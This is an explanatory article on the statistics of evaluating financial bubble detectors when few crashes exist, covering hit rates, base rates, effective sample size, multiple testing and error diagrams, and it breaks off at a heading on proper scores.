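# Can real-time bubble detection methods be evaluated fairly on so few historical crashes?

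## What does a bubble detector claim, and when is it right?

A financial bubble is a rise in an asset's price to well above what its expected income justifies. That income is dividends for a share and rent for a house. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) gives much the same definition and says it can be hard to tell whether a bubble is under way. The usual examples are American shares in 1929, internet shares in the late 1990s and American houses before 2008, all of which ended in a steep fall. To count such falls, researchers define a crash as a fall larger than a stated size within a stated time, for example 40% within two years.

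Investors want to get out before a crash, and central banks want time to prepare for one. Economists, and later physicists, have therefore built detectors, which are rules that turn the data available on a given date into an alarm or a crash probability. These rules are hard to judge, partly because large crashes are rare and partly because an alarm can mean different things.

### Three claims in one alarm

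An alarm may mean that a bubble exists now, that a crash has become more likely than usual, or that the bubble will end between two given dates. People often confuse these claims. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, put the chance that markets are in an AI bubble at 97%. The title adds that the bubble is bursting now and that a major collapse should be expected, but neither follows from the 97%.

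The 97% estimate comes from an index of press coverage. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that the researchers had language models go through some 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, scored the ones about financial markets for signs of speculation, and fed the scores into three statistical models. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that two alternative models in the study gave about 40%, so the choice of model determines whether a bubble looks almost certain or less likely than not.

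Each claim needs a different test. To confirm that a bubble exists, a tester has to know what the asset was worth on the day of the alarm. To test a claim about crash risk, the tester only has to count whether crashes follow alarms more often than they follow ordinary dates. If the detector gives probabilities, a crash should follow about 30% of the dates it marks "30%". Neither a single crash nor a single calm year can settle a claim of this kind. To test a claim about when bubbles will end, the tester compares how many ended inside their forecast windows with how many would have ended inside randomly placed windows of the same width. This also requires a rule for what counts as an end, since a boom can level off without crashing.

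A method can make one claim without making the others. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) treats the existence of a bubble and the timing of its end as separate hypotheses, and compares them to diagnosing cancer and forecasting how long the patient has left. In *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported that a statistical test put both the S&P 500 share index and gold in "explosive territory", but warned that the test gives no information on when a bubble may burst.

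### Why the existence claim has no answer key

The trouble with checking whether a bubble exists is that nobody observes what an asset is worth. Gürkaynak (2005), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, surveyed two decades of attempts to get round this. Most start from the same equation for the price of a share:

$$P_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{E_t(d_{t+i})}{(1+r)^i} + B_t$$

The sum is the fundamental value, which is all the dividends $d$ that investors expect on date $t$, discounted at the return $r$ that they require. The bubble $B_t$ is the rest of the price $P_t$. The tester can observe the price but has to make assumptions about investors' expectations and required return, and the estimated size of the bubble depends on those assumptions.

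Small changes in assumed dividend growth or required return can greatly change a share's estimated value. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of 5 next year and investors require a return of 7%. If dividends grow by 2% a year forever, the share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = 100. If they grow by 4%, it is worth 167. It is also worth 167 if growth is 2% and the required return is 5%. A price of 160 is therefore either 60% too high or slightly too low, depending on a difference of two percentage points in a number nobody can look up.

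Every bubble test is therefore also a test of a model of fundamentals. When the data contradict the model, there may be a bubble, or one of the model's other assumptions may be false. The standard assumptions, none of them very believable, are that investors do not mind risk, that the return they require never changes, and that dividends will keep behaving as they did in the past.

Gürkaynak's survey describes several cases in which the same prices can be explained with or without a bubble. Robert Shiller found in 1981 that American share prices swing far more than later dividends could justify, and other economists suggested a bubble as the cause. John Cochrane then found that reasonable changes in the return investors require could account for the swings without a bubble. Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld found in 1991 that prices respond nonlinearly to dividends, as they would if a bubble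 grew along with dividends. John Driffill and Martin Sola got about as good a fit without a bubble by letting dividend growth switch between two regimes. Gürkaynak calls the choice between the two explanations a matter of "taste and personal preference". The survey is two decades old, but the BIS cited it in December 2025 in a text that treats identifying bubbles as an open question.

A crash does not prove that there was a bubble. The share in the example drops from about 160 to 100 if a bubble bursts, but it drops just as far if investors lower the growth they expect from 4% to 2%, and they may have had good reasons for both expectations. Krugman (2026) wrote *Pop! Goes the Bubble* while AI shares were already tumbling, and still said he was less confident that they had been in a bubble than he had been about housing twenty years earlier.

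Sometimes it is possible to know whether an asset is overpriced. The economist Richard Thaler likes the example of a closed-end fund, a company that owns listed securities and whose own shares trade separately, so anyone can compare the share price with the value of the holdings. One such fund, with the ticker symbol CUBA, owned nothing in Cuba, yet it went from a discount of 10 to 15% to a premium of 70% when President Obama announced warmer relations with the island. Researchers also know where the bubbles are in simulated prices, because they put them there. But people want warning of bubbles in whole industries and national housing markets, which have no published net asset value.

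Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, offers a partial solution. A bubble of the kind in the equation has to grow explosively, and dividends hardly ever do, so explosive prices without explosive dividends are strong evidence of a bubble. This argument is convincing for a broad share index but weaker for young industries, where people most want reliable warnings. Engsted concedes this for some technology shares of the 1990s, whose expected earnings may themselves have grown explosively for a while.

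Even a perfect estimate of value would not settle whether a market is in a bubble, since not everyone defines a bubble by value. *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) defines it by psychological contagion, in which news of rising prices excites investors and the excitement spreads from person to person, along with stories that might justify the rise. *Green Bubbles* (Vriz and Grossi, 2024) notes that other researchers look for a shift in average returns, volatility or trading volume. Two detectors can therefore give different results for the same market because they test for different things.

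### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama, the economist best known for the hypothesis that prices reflect all available information, thinks the word "bubble" has done more harm than good. In a debate that Chicago Booth Review filmed in 2016, Richard Thaler defined bubbles as prices above a rational valuation. "That's great, but what's the test of that?" Fama replied. He wanted "a systematic way of identifying them", by which he meant a way to predict that the rise will end. He had already said in his Nobel lecture that people commonly use the word to mean an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

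Fama's test makes a detector's claim checkable by using later prices instead of value, which nobody can observe. But Engsted points out that a bubble can exist and still fail the test. Suppose buyers know that they are overpaying and expect to sell to someone else for more. If the bubble has a 10% chance of bursting in any year and investors require a return of 5%, it has to grow by about 17% in each year that it survives, because 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05. The average return is then ordinary, so no decline is predictable even though there is a bubble. Even if every detector failed Fama's test, bubbles could still exist, though the detectors would have little to offer.

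Whether a bubble can be predicted also depends on what "predict" means. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) studied American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by 100 percentage points. Their average returns over the next two years were about the same as the market's, so Fama is right if predicting a bubble means predicting low returns. But their chance of a 40% fall within two years was 53%, compared with 20% for industries that had beaten the market by only 50 points. Both results can hold because some industries kept rising, and even those that crashed first rose another 30% over six months, on average. Knowing about the higher risk of a crash is therefore useful to a bank supervisor, but someone betting on a fall could go broke before it came.

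### Four families of detector

Tests for explosive prices look for periods when a price grows faster and faster, beyond what a random walk would produce. The best known is the PSY test, named after Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It uses the price series without estimating what the asset is worth.

Log-periodic models fit a curve with accelerating growth and increasingly frequent oscillations to the price. In the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, the curve ends at a critical time, which its users interpret as the most probable end of the bubble.

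Run-up rules signal a bubble when a price has risen by more than a set amount, and valuation rules do so when a price is far above a benchmark. The investment firm GMO sets its threshold at two standard deviations above the long-term trend of the real price (Grantham, 2026, *Valuing AI*).

Credit-based early-warning indicators track how fast households and firms are borrowing, usually relative to national income. They are designed mainly to predict banking crises, which often coincide with falls in house and share prices but are not the same event.

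### Counting alarms and crashes

Scoring a claim about crash risk starts with a four-cell table. This example uses invented numbers for 100 separate two-year periods, with a detector consulted once at the start of each. A crash is a fall of at least 40%.

| | Crash within two years | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

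The hit rate is the share of crashes preceded by an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of crash-free periods in which the detector raised an alarm, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a crash, here 8 of 26, or 31%. Someone who has just received an alarm needs the precision, although an advertisement for the detector would quote the hit rate.

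A hit rate is meaningless by itself, since a detector that always sounds an alarm scores 100%. Precision needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often crashes occur. Here the base rate is 10%, so a crash is roughly three times as likely after an alarm as in an average period. Precision also falls when crashes are rarer. With 5 crashes in 100 periods and the same hit rate and false positive rate, the detector produces 4 hits and 19 false alarms, and precision drops to 17%.

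Changing the definition of a crash changes the scores even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a crash is now a fall of at least 30%, and that falls of between 30% and 40% occurred in 4 of the 18 false alarms and 6 of the 72 quiet periods. The hit rate drops to 12 of 20, or 60%, while precision rises to 12 of 26, or 46%. The detector looks worse by hit rate and better by precision, but its precision has fallen relative to the base rate, which has doubled to 20%.

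The choice of horizon also affects how real cases are scored. Greenwood and colleagues describe American health-sector shares, which rose by more than 100% between April 1976 and April 1978. An alarm in April 1978 would have been false on a two-year horizon, because the shares kept rising by more than 65% a year on average for three years and had no significant fall until 1981. On a four- or five-year horizon, the same alarm might count as a hit, even though investors who ignored it could still have come out well ahead. Money that compounds at 65% for three years grows to about four and a half times the original stake, and a 40% fall from there still leaves 2.7 times the stake. Longer horizons generally make alarms look more accurate, since most markets fall hard eventually, so the base rate has to be calculated over the same horizon.

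Some alarms fit into no cell. BIS flagged gold in December 2025, and its *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* had appeared by the following March. The December text gave neither a size of fall nor a deadline, so nobody can say whether the alarm was a hit without making up the rule afterwards.

### In-sample fit, backtest and prospective test

The same four cells can hold very different evidence, depending on when the tester chose the method and the rules.

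An in-sample fit is a result on the same data used to build or tune the method. If a researcher tries fifty thresholds, keeps the one that best separates past crashes from past booms, and then reports how well it separates them, the score is mostly a result of having tried so many thresholds.

In a backtest, the tester imitates real-time use on past data by running the detector on prices only up to, say, March 1999, recording the result, and then moving forward a month. This is much better, but the tester may already know what happened in 2000. Wilkins reports that Grotteria and Othen's press index reached 94% before the dot-com crash. That result is a backtest at best, since everyone involved knew how the boom ended.

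A prospective test fixes the method, the forecast and the scoring rule before the outcome occurs. Fama told Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that theories about beating the market have to face this kind of test, because somebody can always supply a causal story afterwards. Woodard and colleagues believe that bubbles are predictable, but they agree that prospective tests are needed. They write that researchers keep adjusting their procedures, so the events they claim to have predicted become moving targets. Their remedy was to lock up forecasts in advance and publish all of them later, including the failures.

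The researchers did not fix the scoring rule in advance. When they opened the November 2010 forecasts in May 2011, they scored each one −1, 0 or 1, a method they called "somewhat subjective", and they were still looking for adequate measures of success. A sceptic could have scored the same forecasts and reached a different total.

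## How many crashes are there to test against?

The number of cases available for counting hits and false alarms depends heavily on which rises and falls are included. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, searched a monthly price index of large American shares. They found no twelve-month period in which the market doubled, so a rule that requires one leaves nothing to test. Allowing three years for the doubling produced 65 cases, and in 10 of them the market lost the whole gain within five years. Requiring only a 50% rise over three years produced 394 cases and 50 full reversals.

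Even these counts are inflated, because the three-year windows overlap and a single boom can be counted dozens of times. The 10 reversals may come from one or two historical episodes. Goetzmann and colleagues write that precise odds computed from so few overlapping cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

### Forty American run-ups

One national market has too few booms for statistics, so Greenwood and colleagues looked at industries. They took American share returns from January 1926 to March 2014 and sorted the companies into 48 industries. To count as a run-up, an industry had to double in two years, beat the market by 100 percentage points, and have returned at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. After each run-up they ignored the industry for two years, to avoid counting the same boom every month.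 They defined a crash as a 40% fall that began at any point in the two years after the run-up.

They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Two years later, the industries that crashed had lost 42% on average and the others had gained 46%. The average return for all 40 was 0%, though very few had returns close to that.

Most of the crashes were sudden, with 17 of the 21 industries losing at least 20% in a single month. But some began long after the industry met the conditions. Coal shares began to fall as soon as they met them in June 2008, while computer hardware met them in March 1999 and rose another 113% over 17 months before collapsing. In the nine cases where the crash began within three months, the average return over the first year was −41%. In the other twelve it was +22%, even though an alarm on the date the industry met the conditions would have been just as correct.

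A crash by this definition does not have to leave investors with a loss. Precious metals shares met the conditions in December 1979, roughly doubled again and then fell by 48%, but two years after the alarm date they were still up 9%.

### Ordinary returns, unusual risk

The average returns that support Fama are measured for these industries relative to the market, which itself earned about 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills over the two years after the run-ups. On average, an investor who sold a booming industry would have gained nothing by buying the whole market, but would have gained about 10 percentage points by buying Treasury bills. With 40 cases, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

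To measure crash risk, Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count for five sizes of run-up, in US industries and in a sample of foreign ones. The last row of the table gives the base rate.

| Minimum run-up | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
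| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

In the US, a run-up of 50% is a weak predictor of a crash, since the crash rate afterward is only slightly above the base rate. After a run-up of 150%, a crash is likely, and this is the part of the evidence that goes against Fama. Average returns also become negative at the two highest thresholds, though the statistical evidence for that is weak.

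A higher threshold gives better precision but leaves fewer crashes to study, about 34 at 50% and only 12 at 150%. The five rows are also not independent confirmations, because an industry that gains 150% has already gained 100%, so the same booms appear in several rows.

Crashes may be more common after run-ups simply because booming industries are volatile, and volatile shares often fall by 40%. Greenwood and colleagues compared industries with similar past volatility and still found many more crashes after run-ups. They also found that further booms were no more common after larger run-ups. Goetzmann and colleagues disagree on this last point. Using data up to 2024, they found that both crashes and further booms were more likely than usual in industries that had doubled in twelve months, as one would expect of volatile industries.

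The disagreement may come partly from the scoring. The earlier study counts a fall of 40% at any time within two years as a crash, but it counts a further boom only if the industry is at least 40% ahead of Treasury bills at the end of the two years. Computer hardware more than doubled after its alarm date, yet the study counts it as a crash and not as a boom. Both studies find that crashes are more common after booms, so that result looks fairly reliable. It is less clear that crashes become more likely without further booms also becoming more likely.

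### What set the crashes apart

If about half of all run-ups crash, a useful detector has to distinguish those that crash from those that don't. Greenwood and colleagues compared the two groups on 11 features that investors could have observed at the time. The run-ups that crashed had been steeper towards the end, with 123 percentage points of the two-year gain coming in the second year, compared with 91 for the others. Volatility had risen in the industries that crashed and fallen slightly in the others. In the industries that crashed, more of the companies had recently issued shares (34% against 22%), and newer companies had risen more than older ones. The whole market also tended to be more expensive relative to past earnings in the run-ups that crashed.

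With 11 features and 40 cases, some differences will appear by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence for each feature as the number tested rises. Only the steepening of the price passed this test, at the lenient 10% level. Six features passed under a looser method, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false.

Company age illustrates how little we can conclude from 40 cases. The industries that crashed consisted of older companies than the ones that survived in the American data, but younger ones in the foreign data. A detector built on American history alone could have learned the relationship between age and crashes backwards.

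The foreign sample was meant to provide this sort of check. It covers broad sectors of national stock markets between 1985 and 2014 and contains 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed. Average returns after the run-ups again matched the local market. But the crash rate of 50% was about twice the foreign base rate, while the American crash rate was nearly four times the American base rate. Steepening prices and high market valuations were warning signs in both samples.

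But adding countries provides fewer independent episodes than the number of run-ups suggests. The internet boom appears separately in ten countries, among them Germany, Japan and India, and most of the data come from 1996 or later.

### National markets that doubled

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, counted booms in whole national markets. The data cover about 40 countries from 1900 to 2014, including several whose markets disappeared through war or revolution. A boom means the market doubled within one calendar year or, under a looser definition, within three. A crash means it had fallen by half when measured one or five years after the boom.

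Two versions of the paper, revised a month apart, give different counts. The December version adjusts returns for inflation, while the January tables mostly use unadjusted dollar returns.

| | December 2015 | January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled in one year | 58 | 72 |
| of these, halved in the next year | 4 (6.9%) | 3 (4.2%) |
| of these, at half or less after five years | 10 (17.2%) | 11 (15.3%) |
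| of these, doubled again after five years | 13 (22.4%) | 19 (26.4%) |
| Doubled in three years | 346 | 460 |
| of these, at half or less after five years | 34 (9.8%) | 47 (10.4%) |
| Base rate of halving over five years | 8.5% | 6.3% |

The December and January versions both show that most booms did not end with the market losing half its value, and that a market that had doubled in a year was more likely to double again over the next five years than to halve. But they differ on individual cases. In Goetzmann's December figures, Argentina's market doubled in 1989 and lost 71% the next year, but the January list omits that boom. With only four crashes in the sample, leaving one out removes a quarter of them.

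These crash rates are far below the 53% for American industries, partly because a halving is a bigger fall than 40% and partly because a national market is usually more diversified than one of its industries. The five-year count also uses only the market's value at the end of the five years, so it leaves out a crash if prices recover enough by then. At the end of 1931 American shares were worth 40% of their value at the end of 1928, after inflation, but by the end of 1933 they had recovered to 64%, so the 1929 crash is not among the 34 in the table.

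Applying the 40%-within-two-years rule to the year-end values in the December list brings the two studies closer together. Twelve of the 58 booms (21%) then end in a crash, and two more are right at the 40% threshold. The rule change alone raises the count to 12 from the four crashes that Goetzmann counted in the year after the boom. Year-end values miss falls that happened and reversed within a year, so the true number is probably higher.

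The base rates also differ, and they matter more than the raw crash rates for judging a detector. An American industry was nearly four times as likely to crash after a run-up as in an ordinary period. For national markets over five years, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.4, depending on how a boom was defined and which version of the data was used. The industry base rate is therefore the wrong benchmark for alarms about whole countries.

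### The booms that histories leave out

Many discussions of bubbles start from a much shorter list: the South Sea Company in 1720, American shares in 1929 and internet shares in 2000. Booms are usually remembered because they burst, so such a list cannot show what share of booms end in a crash. If the American industry sample included only its 21 crashes, a reader might conclude that a doubling in price almost always leads to a crash.

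Studying only crashes can also make a useless warning sign look good. Accounts of the internet bubble often mention frantic trading, and Greenwood and colleagues found unusually heavy trading in the run-ups that crashed. But trading was just as heavy in the run-ups that did not crash, and fast-growing sales were common in both groups.

Goetzmann gives an example of a boom that a bubble-spotter would have misjudged. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, doubled in 1602 while their yield fell from 3% to 1.5%. Anyone who sold in 1603 missed a further 20-year boom and was not proved right until 1683, when the shares returned to their former price.

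Systematic counts reduce this bias but do not remove it, because researchers know the famous cases when they choose their rules. Goetzmann added the three-year definition to include the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues point out that their 100% threshold catches most of the episodes historians call bubbles. Still, these rules also include less famous booms, some of which ended quietly.

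### How many of the forty are separate?

Several of the 40 run-ups were parts of the same event, so they provide fewer than 40 independent tests. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all had run-ups in 1999 or early 2000, and all four crashed. A detector that warned about technology shares in 1999 would score four hits for essentially one correct judgment. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistical tests for run-ups in the same calendar year. They chose not to merge the industries into larger episodes, because a forecaster would not have known in advance which ones belonged together.

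The dates of the run-ups allow a rough estimate of how much independent evidence there is. Suppose a group starts with one run-up and takes in every other run-up that begins no more than 24 months later, since their two-year outcomes then overlap. This gives 16 groups:

| Start of run-ups in the group | Run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 4 | 4 |
| 1936–37 | 2 | 2 |
| 1939, 1946, 1954, 1958 (four groups) | 1 each | 0 |
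| 1961 | 1 | 1 |
| 1965–67 | 6 | 0 |
| 1968 | 2 | 2 |
| 1972 | 2 | 2 |
| 1976–78 | 3 | 0 |
| 1979–80 | 4 | 3 |
| 1992 | 3 | 0 |
| 1999–2000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2003–05 | 2 | 0 |
| 2007–08 | 2 | 2 |

"Start" means the month in which the industry first met the conditions. In 15 of the 16 groups, either every industry crashed or none did. The only exception is 1979–80, when healthcare shares kept rising while precious metals, oil and construction crashed. Once we know whether one industry in a group crashed, the others add very little information.

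Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\sum m^2}{n} - 1\right)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of run-ups, $m$ is the number in each group, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The squared group sizes add up to 136, and 136/40 is 3.4. The effective number would be 40 if outcomes were unrelated, and 40/3.4, or about 12, if they were identical within each group. The outcomes in the table give a $\rho$ of about 0.88, so the effective number is about 13. That is less than the number of groups because a few large groups, such as the six run-ups of 1965–67, affect the overall crash rate more than groups with only one run-up.

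The answer depends on where the groups begin and end. The last run-up of 1967, which did not crash, came only six months before the two of May 1968, which did, and a different boundary would put all three in one group. Grouping by calendar year instead gives 25 groups and an effective number of about 21, but it separates the technology run-ups of 1999 from those of early 2000. A reasonable range for the effective number is therefore about 13 to 21. The crash rate hardly changes, since half of the 16 groups crashed or mostly crashed, but it is much less certain than a rate based on 40 independent cases. Forecasts issued together for several markets, as in the Financial Bubble Experiment, may not be independent either.

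The 16 groups cover 84 years, or about one every five years, and only half of them led to crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues extended the industry count to 2024, with slightly modified rules, and found 48 booms. They also found 52 in older data for 1871 to 1938, but some of these are also in the original sample because the two datasets overlap in the late 1920s and 1930s.

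## What can a handful of crashes prove?

Suppose a market has had six crashes, and a detector that signals a bubble 20% of the time was signaling one before five of them. This record, which is better than that of most real detectors, makes luck an unlikely explanation, provided that the crashes were separate events and nobody picked the detector from among many. Even then, the record gives only a rough idea of how good the detector is.

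### Five out of six

A useless detector that is on 20% of the time has a 20% chance of being on before any particular crash. The chance that it is on before at least five of six is

$$6 \times 0.2^5 \times 0.8 + 0.2^6 = 0.0016$$

The first term is the chance of catching exactly five crashes, which can happen in six ways, and the second is the chance of catching all six. The total is 0.16%, or one in 625. Seismologists also have few large events to work with, and *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) uses the same binomial calculation to test earthquake alarms.

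The hit rate is much harder to estimate precisely. Detecting five out of six crashes gives a rate of 83%, but the 95% interval, the range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 36% to 99.6%. The detector may therefore miss anywhere from almost no crashes to nearly two thirds of them.

| Crashes caught | Chance of doing at least this well by luck | 95% interval for the hit rate |
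|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 9.9% | 12% to 88% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.7% | 22% to 96% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.16% | 36% to 99.6% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.006% | 54% to 100% |

The chance of scoring this well by luck changes by a factor of 6 to 25 with a single crash. If one of the five hits was a fall of 39% and the definition requires 40%, the detector's score goes from five of six to four of five, and the chance rises from 0.16% to 0.67%. If the crash was real but the alarm came a week too late, the score is four of six and the chance is 1.7%.

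### When luck is the wrong comparison

The formula assumes that crashes are independent, but the grouping of American run-ups suggests that several crashes can easily belong to one episode. If the six crashes were really four separate episodes and the detector caught three of them, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be 2.7% instead of 0.16%.

A real case from seismology closely resembles the example. In 1999 Vladimir Kossobokov and colleagues reported that their method had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997. They used the same kind of binomial sum to put the statistical significance "beyond 99%". Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, object that such calculations place earthquakes at random times while keeping the alarms fixed, whereas real earthquakes cluster and alarms depend on earlier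 earthquakes.

To show how much this matters, Luen and Stark invented a deliberately naive rule. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. In data for 2000 to 2004, it correctly predicted 85 of 2,013 earthquakes. They then shuffled the earthquake dates 1,000 times, and the same alarms never caught more than 48. By the usual standard, the rule's success is statistically significant (p < 0.001), although it misses about 95% of earthquakes and requires no understanding of them.

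Financial trouble clusters in time too, so a detector that merely responds to recent turbulence can also do better than chance. Luen and Stark recommend comparing a method with a simple rule instead of with chance. For American industries, the doubling rule is an obvious choice, since about half of the industries that met it went on to crash. A complicated detector that raises alarms equally often and has a precision of 50% adds nothing to that rule.

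### The best of fifty

Detectors have settings, such as the length of price history they use and the level that triggers an alarm. Suppose a researcher tries 50 useless and independent variants, each on 20% of the time, and reports the best. The chance that at least one of them catches five or more of the six crashes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0016)^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. The Bonferroni correction gives nearly the same answer by multiplying 0.16% by 50. What looked like a one-in-625 result is now closer to one in 13, which is weak evidence.

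Fifty variants is a plausible number. *Testing the seismic quiescence hypothesis through retrospective trials of alarm-based earthquake prediction* reports on 210 models scored against four large earthquakes. The researchers at least marked the models that did well in a separate learning period and disclosed how many they tried. With 210 independent useless variants, the chance that at least one matches the five-out-of-six record is 29%.

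Variants of one detector usually resemble each other, so 50 of them give fewer than 50 independent chances to get lucky, and correcting for all 50 is too harsh. But researchers rarely count the variants they abandoned early or those colleagues had already tried on the same crashes. The two problems on this list also make each other worse. If the six crashes are really four episodes and the best of 50 variants caught three of them, luck alone would produce a result that good about 75% of the time.

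### How many alarms are right?

Even a detector with a well-established hit rate can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Write $h$ for the hit rate, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the chance of a crash in each period is 5%. Over 1,000 periods, it would catch 40 of the 50 expected crashes and raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 periods without a crash. So 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right.

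Most of the errors come from the large number of quiet periods, so reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the remaining crashes would. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 46%.

The base rate is also estimated from the same few crashes. Six crashes in 120 periods is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%. Over that range, this detector's precision goes from 14% to about 50%, even if its hit rate and false positive rate are known exactly.

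Precision equals the hit rate times the base rate, divided by the share of time under alarm. For the detector that caught five of six crashes, a base rate of 5% gives 0.83 × 0.05 / 0.20, or 21%. If its true hit rate is 36%, precision is only 9%. Precision cannot exceed 25% even if the detector catches every crash, because its alarm is on four times as often as crashes happen.

Base rates matter for judging detectors as well as alarms. Imagine 1,000 proposed detectors, each with its alarm on 20% of the time, of which 10 work and have a hit rate of 80%. About 7 of those 10 would catch at least five of six crashes, and so would 1 or 2 of the 990 useless ones. A detector with that record therefore probably works. If only one in 1,000 works, most detectors with that record are useless. The probability that such a detector is useless depends on how common good detectors are, and is not the same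 as the 0.16% chance that a useless detector has that record. Someone who agrees with Fama that good detectors are very rare can accept the calculation and reasonably doubt that the detector works.

### Finley's tornadoes

Rare events also make it easy to score well by never predicting them. The standard example is 140 years old. In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

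| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

But Finley's forecasts showed some skill. He issued 100 tornado warnings and 28 were right, a precision of 28%. The base rate was 1.8%, so about two of 100 random warnings would have been right. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a fairer measure the same year, the hit rate minus the false positive rate. It gives zero for any forecaster who always says the same thing, and 0.52 for Finley. Gilbert's own measure, which subtracts the hits expected by chance but ignores most of the correct "no tornado"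 forecasts, gives him 0.22.

This table is still easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, puts the odds that a tornado forecast was a hit at roughly 45 to 1. The actual odds were 28 to 72. The 45 is an odds ratio, the odds of a tornado after a warning divided by the odds after no warning.

### Error diagrams and ROC curves

A detector usually has a threshold, and lowering it catches more crashes but also raises more alarms. An error diagram shows this trade-off by plotting the share of crashes missed (vertical axis) against the share of time under alarm (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold. A detector that is never on sits at the top left, missing every crash, and one that is always on sits at the bottom right. Random alarms lie on the straight line between them. A perfect detector would be near the bottom left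 corner, catching every crash with very brief alarms.

On the plot, the detector that caught five of the six crashes is at 20% of time under alarm and 17% of crashes missed, while a useless detector with the same alarm time would be expected to miss 80%. With only six crashes, the curve can move down only in steps of a sixth. At 20% of time under alarm, a detector has to catch at least four of the six before the probability of doing that well by luck falls below 5%. This minimum applies only to a threshold chosen in advance, because searching the whole curve for its best point is another way of trying variants.

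Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, drew error diagrams for a log-periodic detector of market rebounds, the mirror image of crashes. They identified features of past rebounds in S&P 500 prices before 1975 and tested them on prices from 1975 to 2009, so this was a backtest and not just an in-sample fit. An alarm lasted while their index was above the threshold and for 40 days afterwards, and they counted those extra days as time under alarm. The curves fell steeply, which they took as a sign of "very significant predictive ability".

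The diagram can be reduced to one number by dividing the hit rate by the share of time under alarm, which gives about 4 for the five-out-of-six detector. *ANADEF* (2026), which presents an earthquake alarm, warns that this ratio can become very large in small samples when alarms are very brief. A detector that is on 1% of the time and happens to catch one of six crashes gets a ratio of 17, even though a useless detector that is on equally often would do as well about 6% of the time. Subtracting the share of time under alarm from the hit rate is safer, and gives 0.63 for the first detector and 0.16 for the second.

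The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate. When crashes are rare, the false positive rate is nearly the same as the share of time under alarm, so the ROC curve is almost the error diagram turned upside down. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen period before a crash than to a randomly chosen quiet one. An area of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of period perfectly.

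The ROC curve leaves out the base rate. A detector with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false positive rate has the same point on the curve whether crashes follow 5% of periods or 0.5%, although its precision is 30% in the first case and 4% in the second. A curve of precision against hit rate shows the difference, and for rare events it usually makes a detector look much worse.

The choice of threshold depends on what a missed crash and a false alarm cost, so neither diagram can settle it. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) adds that the link between the diagram and the best strategy can fail if switching an alarm on and off has its own cost. Investors face such a cost because each switch means selling or buying.

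### Proper scores

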